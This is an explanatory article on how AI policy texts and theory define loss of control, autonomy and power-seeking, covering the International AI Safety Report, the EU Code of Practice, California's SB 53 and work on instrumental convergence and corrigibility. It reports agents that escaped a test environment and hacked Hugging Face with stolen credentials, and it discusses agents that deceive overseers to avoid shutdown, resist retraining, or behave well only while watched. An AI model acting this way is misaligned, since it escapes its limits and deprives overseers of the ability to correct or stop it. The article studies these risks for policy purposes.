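# How AI policy texts define loss of control, autonomy and power-seeking

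## The texts, and what their definitions are used for

Loss of control is a category of risk in official texts on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). At its broadest, it means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase now appears in an international scientific assessment, a European compliance document and a California statute, often near the terms "autonomy" and "power-seeking". Autonomy means acting without step-by-step human direction. Power-seeking comes from AI theory, where it means acting to keep or widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Policy texts that use the term usually leave it undefined. Instrumental convergence underlies both ideas. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources.

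The texts' definitions of "loss of control" differ in how severe the outcome has to be and how long it has to last. Much of this difference is due to purpose, because a scientist summarising research needs different wording from a legislator deciding which events a company must report.

### Who wrote them, and whom they bind

Two laws back these definitions: the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Both are in force as of December 2026. The other texts are voluntary or purely informative.

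The *International AI Safety Report* surveys research on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, started the series, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel. The Report has no legal force, makes no specific policy recommendations and does not claim to speak for the governments that supported it.

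Two of the Report's headings can mislead a reader who comes from the law. Bengio and colleagues place loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", beside ordinary unreliability. Under "systemic risks" they place effects on the labour market and "risks to human autonomy". In EU law, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. The EU treats loss of control as a systemic risk in this sense.

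The European text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission appointed the Code's chairs as independent experts nine months before its release, according to the chairs' own statement, which the Future of Life Institute hosts. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act itself still obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show compliance some other way. The Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers whose models fall under Article 55 of the Act, which covers systemic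 risk.

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). According to the copy of the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have most of the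 duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report an incident but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

The statute also provides for a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model", with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the two definitions that determine what a developer has to assess and report.

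It is uncertain how long SB 53 will keep its present form. By its own terms, it gives way to federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one attempt in Congress to displace state AI laws, and KPMG (2026) warned clients in August that a federal executive order could still bring challenges. In California, the pressure is toward more regulation. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, described an order of 18 September in which Newsom told state agencies to recommend measures on kill switches and wider incident reporting by 16 November. The day after that deadline, Moses listed SB 53 as current law, alongside two newer laws on AI auditors, and mentioned no change to SB 53's definitions.

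The wording of California's law matters in other states too. New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the definitions in all three laws nearly identical, so a flaw in one is probably in the others.

Government AI safety institutes produce the remaining documents. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and also supplies staff to the Report's secretariat. Its American counterpart has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025. These institutes test models and publish their methods and results. Their working definitions specify what an experiment measures. Publishing a definition does not oblige developers to do anything, although a regulator or a company may later adopt it.

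Some of the same people worked on several of these texts. Bengio chairs the Report and also chaired one of the Code's working groups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) advises on how California should implement SB 53. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the group that wrote it, which included Ziosi, a former vice-chair for the Code, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Report. This overlap is not improper, since the field is small, but it means that agreement between the Report and the Code does not amount to two independent judgements.

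### Three jobs for one phrase

A definition needs the least precision when it only describes a scenario for readers to picture. It can be broad and a little vague at the edges, because including a borderline case has no consequences for anyone.

A definition can also oblige a developer to assess a risk. Before major decisions such as a release, signatories of the Code have to identify the systemic risks that a model might pose, and ALLAI (2025) notes that an appendix lists loss of control as one of four risks that need particular attention. A definition used this way has to cover events that have never happened. Making it too broad does little harm, since a false alarm leads only to some wasted testing.

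Reporting leaves less room for a vague definition. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. To know whether the deadline has started, someone at the company has to be able to decide whether an event counts as such an incident.

The difference between these uses mattered for OpenAI in July 2026, when agents running on its experimental models got out of a test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil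 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

"Loss of control" describes this event well enough that the attorney general used the term. The complaint refers to OpenAI's "loss of control", and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes a further passage about the systems at risk in "a future loss-of-control event". An escape from a test environment is also an obvious candidate for any developer's list of risks to assess. But the term did not trigger a duty to report the event, which OpenAI made public voluntarily. SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident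 only where it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported that the hack hurt anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) relays Politico's finding that the incident fell entirely outside the state's disclosure rules. Pho (2026) came to the same view in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

In court, California has called the event a loss of control, although on these accounts its own AI safety law, SB 53, gave it no right to a report. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, both far older than SB 53.

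OpenAI has since asked the legislature to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, the company wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This wording is better for a reporting duty because it depends on what the model did, not on whether an injury followed. It is less clear whether the hack fell outside the law because the models were unreleased. SB 53 already requires the state's reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model, which suggests that the hack was excluded more because of the injury condition than because of the models' stage of development.

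Reporting triggers and assessment criteria are also poor substitutes for each other. A developer that used "death or bodily injury" to decide what to assess would have had little reason to study harmless-looking escapes from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers run risky tests. If a legislature used assessment wording such as "foreseeable and material risk" as a reporting trigger, the 15-day reporting period would have no clear start.

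The Code also requires its signatories to report serious incidents, a separate duty with deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. According to BCLP, a law firm, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A compliance officer can apply either deadline without deciding whether a loss of control occurred.

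| Text | Describes a scenario | Obliges a developer to assess | Obliges a developer to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes, in its chapter on malfunctions | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, briefly, in an appendix | Yes, for signatories | Yes, but the kind of harm sets the deadline |
| SB 53 | Barely: the opening findings mention loss of control | Yes, for large developers, through "catastrophic risk" | Yes, through "critical safety incident" |
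| Safety institute documents | Yes, as a guide to testing | No | No |

### Capability, propensity, affordance and misalignment

Four more words recur in these texts and in the test results that people bring to them.

Capability is what a model can do when it is made to try, regardless of whether it is inclined to do it.

Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice, as opposed to what it is able to do. Testers can measure a capability by pushing the model as hard as they know how, but they can observe a propensity only when the model has some latitude, and preferably when it does not recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often. They worry that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result, and the problem is at least as bad for evidence about propensity.

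An affordance is a resource or opening in a model's surroundings that lets it act, such as internet access or a payment account. An affordance can be removed without changing the model itself.

Misalignment is a model's propensity to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. An estate agent on commission who talks a client into a quick, cheap sale is misaligned with that client, even if the agent means no harm. Users and society do not always want the same thing, so describing a model as misaligned always raises the question of whose intentions it acts against.

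All four were present in the Hugging Face hack. The models had the capability to find an unknown vulnerability. A flawed test environment gave them an affordance, a path to the internet. They took that path when they could have stayed inside the environment, which is evidence of propensity. OpenAI's spokesperson, in the statement that Boone quotes, called such behavior "misaligned model activity". "Misaligned" does not imply that the models had an agenda of their own, and the attorney general's complaint describes models that take destructive and deceptive actions to complete the tasks they were given. A more secure sandbox might have prevented the attack without changing the models' capabilities or propensities.

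The Code lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of systemic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for a model's "capabilities" but never uses the words "propensity" or "affordance".

### The official wording of 2023 and 2024

Earlier official texts treated the subject more briefly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models partly by their potential for "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". It also set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure that California's legislators later used. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of substantial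 risk. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gave as examples circumventing safeguards, deception, and autonomous replication without human approval. Their statement is the only one of the three government texts that separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. At the same summit, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. The Bletchley and Seoul texts have no legal force.

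## What instrumental convergence and power-seeking mean in theory

AI theorists had predicted behaviour like the Seoul ministers' examples years earlier, on the basis of instrumental convergence. This is the claim that we can guess some of the steps a capable agent will take towards its goal without knowing what the goal is. Theorists first argued for it informally, and researchers later proved versions of it for simple mathematical models. How far those proofs apply to real AI systems is still in dispute.

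### From almost any goal to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He defined a "drive" as a tendency that an advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. His first example was self-improvement, since a system can pursue its goal better if it understands its own workings and can upgrade them. Such a system would then clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the system values it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that every irrationality in a system is a chance to improve, so the system should grow more rational as it gains resources.

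Omohundro claims that these tendencies appear by default, unless they are counteracted, so a developer who trains one out of a model has not refuted him.

The term "instrumental convergence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pairs it with an "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a goal the agent values for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine could have calculating digits of pi as its only final goal. This makes advanced agents seem unpredictable, but instrumental convergence makes them somewhat more predictable. Certain intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. He listed five such goals, with exceptions that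 later summaries tend to omit.

| Convergent goal | Why it helps with most final goals | Where Bostrom expected exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal | Software that can copy itself has little need to protect any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goals) | The agent's future actions will serve its present goal only if it still has that goal | Others can see the agent's goals, and it gains their trust by changing them |
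| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable advisers, or learning costs more than it is worth |
| Technological perfection | Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values | The technology costs too much to develop or to learn |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal | The agent has no cheap way to get more, or equally strong rivals got there first |

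On this view, even a modest goal can lead to unlimited resource acquisition. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as nothing else has a higher expected value. The example works only because Bostrom assumed that the agent could acquire resources without giving up anything it cares about. If it had to give up even a little, it would eventually stop checking.

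Bostrom disliked the word "drive". People file tax returns because not filing would cause problems that interfere with their other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. An AI agent could likewise pursue resources without having a drive to acquire them, so a regulator looking for power-seeking does not have to find a human-like craving for power.

He also warned that the thesis does not make an agent's specific actions predictable, because a very capable agent could acquire resources by methods nobody has thought of. Any definition that only lists known behaviours could miss such methods.

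### Shutdown and corrigibility

An agent that protects its existence and its goals may come into conflict with the people who run it, since they may want to switch it off or change what it is trying to do. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent that has no incentive to resist. They called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

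- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to tell the programmers about them.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

A maximising agent has an incentive to resist changes to its goals because it judges those changes by the goals it already has. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U, and its programmers realise they should have given it a different one, U*. Even if the agent understands this, it still judges the proposed change by U, and by that standard a future in which it maximises U* is worse. A better understanding of what people want does not remove the incentive, and may even help the agent act as if it maximises U* until nobody can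 correct it.

One obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that this reward can be too low or too high, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if its programmers let it work, and there is a 50% chance that they press the shutdown button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving them, but the effort reduces its reward for working to 9. If it gets no reward for shutting down, its average reward is 5 if it is honest and 8.1 if it deceives them, so it chooses deception.

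Now suppose that the agent's reward for shutdown is 20, and that the same effort can raise the chance that the button is pressed to 90%. Honest behaviour is worth 15 and provoking a shutdown is worth 18.9. Soares and colleagues pointed out that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press the button. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent has no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed only if the reward for shutdown is between 7.75 and 10.25.

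A reward of 10, equal to what the agent could get by working, makes it indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In a model this small, that removes both bad incentives. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down on command, gives it no reason to prevent the command or to cause it, ensures that any successors it builds also obey, and otherwise lets it get on with its task. They knew of no function that met all five requirements.

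They doubted that penalties for deception would work. An agent that gains by misleading people has reason to look for a way to do it that the penalty doesn't define as "deception". As an analogy, they wrote that someone who finds that a toaster design burns bread should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking

Omohundro and Bostrom say little explicitly about power in their papers, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which revisits their argument with newer mathematics. The word became central in later work, and Joseph Carlsmith, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in a way that a regulator could almost use.

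Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines "power" as the kind of thing that is useful to many agents with many different objectives in a given setting. He uses "misaligned power-seeking" for cases where an AI system's objectives cause it to actively try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

This definition leaves out much bad behaviour. Carlsmith described an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to one town when it should supply two. If the cause is a flaw in its objectives, the system is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resisted operators who tried to take it off the grid. The definition also excludes a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price,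 since its objective was not at fault.

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence applies only to highly capable AI systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what power would do for them. He expected that if such a system's objectives were flawed, it would by default seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs.

The words "on at least some inputs" are important for evaluators. Carlsmith distinguished a system that would not seek power on any physically possible input from one that never does so on the inputs it actually receives. Testing can support a claim about the inputs that testers tried, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave once its circumstances change.

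His examples of power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, getting hold of money or computing power, making backup copies, and resisting monitoring or retraining, when designers did not intend these behaviours. The agents in the Hugging Face hack did at least the first two. According to the attorney general, they did so as a means of completing their assigned tasks. A single incident cannot show that most goals would have led to the same behaviour.

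To the objection that plenty of intelligent humans show little interest in power, Carlsmith replied that most people will not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether an agent seeks power therefore depends on its opportunities and what it would have to give up, as well as on its goals. He also allowed that training might produce systems that never consider power-seeking plans, although he suspected this would be difficult to achieve in a system that could see how well those plans would work. He regarded instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and said this part of his argument was one of those where abstractions were most likely to mislead.

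### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which had its conference publication in 2021, turned part of the informal argument into mathematics. Their setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where developers train an agent by rewarding it. The model has these parts:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
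- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
- a reward function R, which gives every state a number;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

An agent with a discount factor γ close to 1 values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

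Write V*(s, R) for the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns when it starts in state s and the reward function is R. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state by averaging this attainable value over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front converts the discounted total into roughly a reward per step, and keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high power if an agent starting there can do well at many different goals. Turner and colleagues gave money as an everyday example of power, and a physically restrained person as an example of someone with little power.

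One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. This definition does not mention motive or the designers' intentions, so an agent could "seek power" in this sense by accident, a case that Carlsmith's definition would exclude.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to choose between accepting shutdown and staying on. Shutdown leads to one outcome, S. Staying on lets the agent choose among three other outcomes, A, B and C. Whichever outcome it reaches lasts forever. The rewards for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

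Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward. An optimal agent accepts shutdown only if S, the shutdown outcome, is the best of the four. Staying on is therefore optimal for three in four reward functions, even though survival has no special value in any of them.

Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Since every outcome lasts forever, the formula for power reduces to the expected reward of the best outcome within reach. After shutdown, the agent can reach only one outcome, which has an expected reward of 1/2. While the agent is still on, it can reach three outcomes, and the best of them has an expected reward of 3/4.

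When Turner and colleagues wrote that "most" reward functions favour an action, they were counting rearrangements of rewards, so their main results did not need random draws. Any four different reward values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest value lands on A, B or C. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent maximises its long-run average reward, and shutdown rules out all the other lasting states it could reach, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

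The tendency weakens quickly if the agent must give up reward to stay on. In the example, if staying on reduces the reward from A, B or C by 0.25 and rewards are uniformly distributed, the share of reward functions that favour staying on drops from 75% to about 50%. With a reduction of 0.5, it drops to about 27%. A developer can therefore change the prediction by lowering the agent's reward for resisting shutdown, without learning anything about its goals.

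A state can have high power even when most goals are better served by avoiding it, because power is an average across goals and a few goals may be served extremely well there. Turner and colleagues gave an example of an environment where seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

Optimal policies describe real AI systems poorly, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. Its results cover any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its parameters, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to others. If there are several ways to redirect a procedure away from shutdown for every way that leads to it, most parameter settings lead to outcomes other than shutdown.

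Training also affects which goals an agent ends up with, because developers reward behaviour they like rather than choosing goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, started from the set of all goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They illustrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

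Krakovna and Kramar then imagined a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not determine how the agent values states it never visited, so swapping the rewards of those states gives another goal that fits the training. The counting argument then works as before. If the agent can reach n lasting states by carrying on, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. That fraction is three-quarters for n = 3, as in the worked example, and 99% for n = 99.

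Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that their proof requires. The agent must have learned a goal, and that goal must have been selected at random from those that fit its training. States and actions are finite, rewards are never negative and the agent is patient. The agent also cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. This last assumption looks the hardest to satisfy for a deployed model, which will meet both familiar and unfamiliar circumstances. In their model, the shutdown state must also be new, so the theorem would not apply to an agent that a developer had shut down many times in training and rewarded for complying.

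*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) uses less mathematics and reaches a more worrying conclusion. It argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A model with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the rewards it earned would strengthen those goals. Once it detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly. The paper describes the last stage, in which such models gain enough power to threaten humanity, as speculative. If its account of the earlier stages is right, good behaviour during training is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

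### What the critics dispute

In a 2022 post called *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner himself questioned the assumption that an agent trained with a reward learns to pursue that reward. Krakovna and Kramar accept the point, and their framework lets the learned goal differ from the reward. But they still assume that the agent learns some goal and acts on it.

In 2024, two philosophers, David Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow, criticized arguments that AI agents will seek power. Thorstad examined several power-seeking theorems and argued that they give no strong support to fears of an AI catastrophe. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepted that some instrumental goals are convergent but did not count power among them. He also warned that if "power" simply means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful by definition, and the claim that agents have reason to seek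 it becomes trivial. Tarsney, who reports both objections, describes them as mainly negative, because Thorstad and Gallow find fault with the existing arguments without claiming to prove that agents will not seek power.

Tarsney himself sees two limits in the theorems. They assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time, which is only one form a goal could take. They also assume environments with a particular structure. Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold across a wide range of goals and situations, so a proof for one kind of goal in one kind of environment supports only a small part of it.

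Bostrom's own wording has also drawn criticism. Sharadin objects, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bostrom spoke of raising the chances that an agent achieves its goal. That is one possible account, but it fits awkwardly with goals that an agent can achieve to a greater or lesser degree.

Tarsney replied with a partial defence. He replaced rewards over time with a decision tree ending in final outcomes, and treated an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give those outcomes. He then considered a "random agent", whose values favour no outcome in advance. A random agent is more likely to choose an option that offers everything another option does and something more. If that option extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will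 accept at least a small risk to get it.

Survival fits this pattern fairly well. An agent that no longer exists can only do nothing, and an agent that survives can usually do that too. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Both cases depend on the agent giving up nothing to gain the extra option. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved a negative result for such choices.

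Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees success instead of giving it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't predict which option a random agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common, so no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

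Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal, and less in a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents are far from absolute power and trying to gain more is risky. This distinction is sensible but awkward for policy, because officials have to classify today's incidents, and the theory is most informative about agents far more capable than the ones involved.

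He also leaves open whether an agent that seeks power must take it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Turner and colleagues likewise wrote that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

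The theorems show that, in simple settings, an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake. They do not give the probability that a particular model will seek power, because they count the possible goals that favor power-seeking, and developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but added that it may be hard to find ones that avoid bad power-seeking. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given language model is disposed to avoid shutdown.

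### Elements that a definition could keep or drop

The theory has five elements that a drafter can take or leave separately.

The first element of the theory is an agent with goals, because the argument concerns systems that choose actions for their consequences. For Carlsmith, the system does not need an explicit utility function, as long as planning toward objectives predicts its behaviour well enough. A definition that does not require an agent with goals can also cover passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect that kind of failure, so including it needs a separate justification.

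The claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power is a prediction about agents in general. It can justify requiring developers to assess a risk before anyone has seen it happen. A reporting rule doesn't need to include it, because by the time someone has to decide whether to report an event, the model has already acted and what it did is a matter of fact.

The means, such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying or acquiring resources, are the easiest element to observe. A list of means covers too much when used alone, because an agent that buys computing time with its owner's permission is also acquiring resources. Carlsmith dealt with this by requiring that designers did not intend the behaviour, and a drafter who borrows the list needs a similar condition. The list will also miss any means that nobody has thought of.

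Defining power as available options is precise in a small formal model, where someone has specified the states and a distribution of goals. Outside such models nobody has specified either, and Tarsney's result means that some pairs of options would have no ranking even if someone did. An evaluator can more easily record the particular affordances that an AI system gained, such as credentials, money or a running copy of itself on another machine.

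In the theory, an agent comes into conflict with its overseers because it resists correction that would interfere with its goal. It need not be hostile or want to escape. A definition that requires an intention to evade control therefore adds a condition that the theory does not predict and that is much harder to prove. A definition that does not require conflict would cover a corrigible agent with a large budget, even though its operators could still stop it whenever they liked.

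## How the International AI Safety Report's definition has changed

The *International AI Safety Report* has defined loss of control three times since May 2024, and the three definitions cover different sets of events. A company that copied the January 2025 definition into its risk policy and one that copied the February 2026 definition could therefore disagree about whether the same incident counts as loss of control.

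### The three definitions

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that they are causing harm. The first full edition, of January 2025, described scenarios in which AI systems are "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining it. The current edition, by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the first half of that definition but replaces the second with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

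The interim definition of loss of control depends heavily on the word "meaningfully". The interim report calls an AI system controllable when humans can meaningfully determine or constrain its behaviour, which repeats the word without explaining it. The report also doesn't specify how long control must be lost. Its glossary has an entry for "autonomy" but none for loss of control.

The 2025 change from "society" to "anyone" excluded cases where someone can control a model but society cannot constrain it. Suppose thieves steal a model and direct it themselves, and no authority can find them. The interim wording arguably covers this case because society cannot constrain the model. Under the two later definitions it is misuse, however severe the harm, because the thieves still control the model.

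Another change widened the range of events that count as loss of control. The interim definition covers only agents, meaning systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. The later definitions cover general-purpose AI systems of any kind, including those that only recommend decisions for officials to sign.

The 2025 and 2026 tests measure different things, although the change may look like a matter of degree. The 2025 test, "no clear path", depends on what people can see at the time, so a response team can apply it during an incident. The 2026 test, "extremely costly or impossible", depends on what regaining control would actually take, which the team may not know until the incident is over. Some hypothetical events show where the definitions differ.

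| Event | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators stop a runaway agent within an hour by revoking its passwords | No | No | No |
| Thieves run a stolen model and nobody can find them | Arguably | No, the thieves control it | No, the thieves control it |
| A model copies itself throughout a cloud provider, and only a week-long shutdown of the provider would remove it | Arguably | No, the path is clear | Yes, if a week's outage is "extremely costly" |
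| For a month nobody knows how to stop an escaped agent, then an engineer finds a cheap fix | Yes, for that month | Yes, for that month | No, regaining control was cheap |
| A benefits agency relies on an AI system that it can no longer check or replace | Yes, if the system is an agent | Yes, as passive loss of control | Set aside in a footnote |

The 2026 definition is therefore neither stricter nor looser than the previous one. It adds events where the remedy is obvious but ruinous, and drops events that nobody knew how to fix at first but that turned out to be easy to fix.

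The International AI Safety Report sets no figure for "extremely costly" and does not specify who has to bear the cost. A week without a cloud provider might bankrupt some of its customers but barely affect national accounts. The report also uses the phrase in two ways. It is part of the definition, but a few paragraphs later the report says that scenarios vary in severity and that the section "focuses on particularly severe scenarios" where regaining control would be that hard. The second use implies that there are milder losses of control, which the section leaves out. A brief escape could therefore count as a loss of control under the later sentence but not under the definition.

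None of the three definitions requires harm, so an agent that nobody can remove would meet them even if it did very little. Bengio, in the interim report, and the January 2025 edition both compared the problem to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

The definition called the scenarios "potential future" scenarios in 2024 and "hypothetical future" scenarios in 2025. The 2026 definition drops "hypothetical" and "future", although the next sentence still calls the scenarios hypothesised. The definition therefore no longer excludes present events, which may matter more over time.

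### Control, and its active and passive loss

Only the January 2025 edition defines control itself in its section on loss of control, as the ability to exercise oversight over an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it is acting in unwanted ways. Under this definition, an operator who can watch a system but cannot stop it lacks control, and so does one who can switch it off but cannot tell when to do so. An operator who could intervene but has no reason to is still in control.

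The same edition divides loss of control into two kinds. In active loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed the system to behave this way, or the behaviour may be unintended. Researchers have paid most attention to unintended cases.

Passive loss of control can happen without such behaviour, when people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

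The second route to passive loss fits the edition's definition badly. If control is an ability, people who stop checking an AI system because they trust it still have control, at least until they forget how to check or dismiss the staff who could. An assessor using the 2025 wording would have to decide when disuse had become inability, and the definition contains no criterion for that.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report moves passive loss of control to a footnote. Its section on loss of control covers the active kind and refers readers to the section on human autonomy, which "partly" discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind. In that section, "autonomy" means a person's capacity for self-rule, not a machine's independence.

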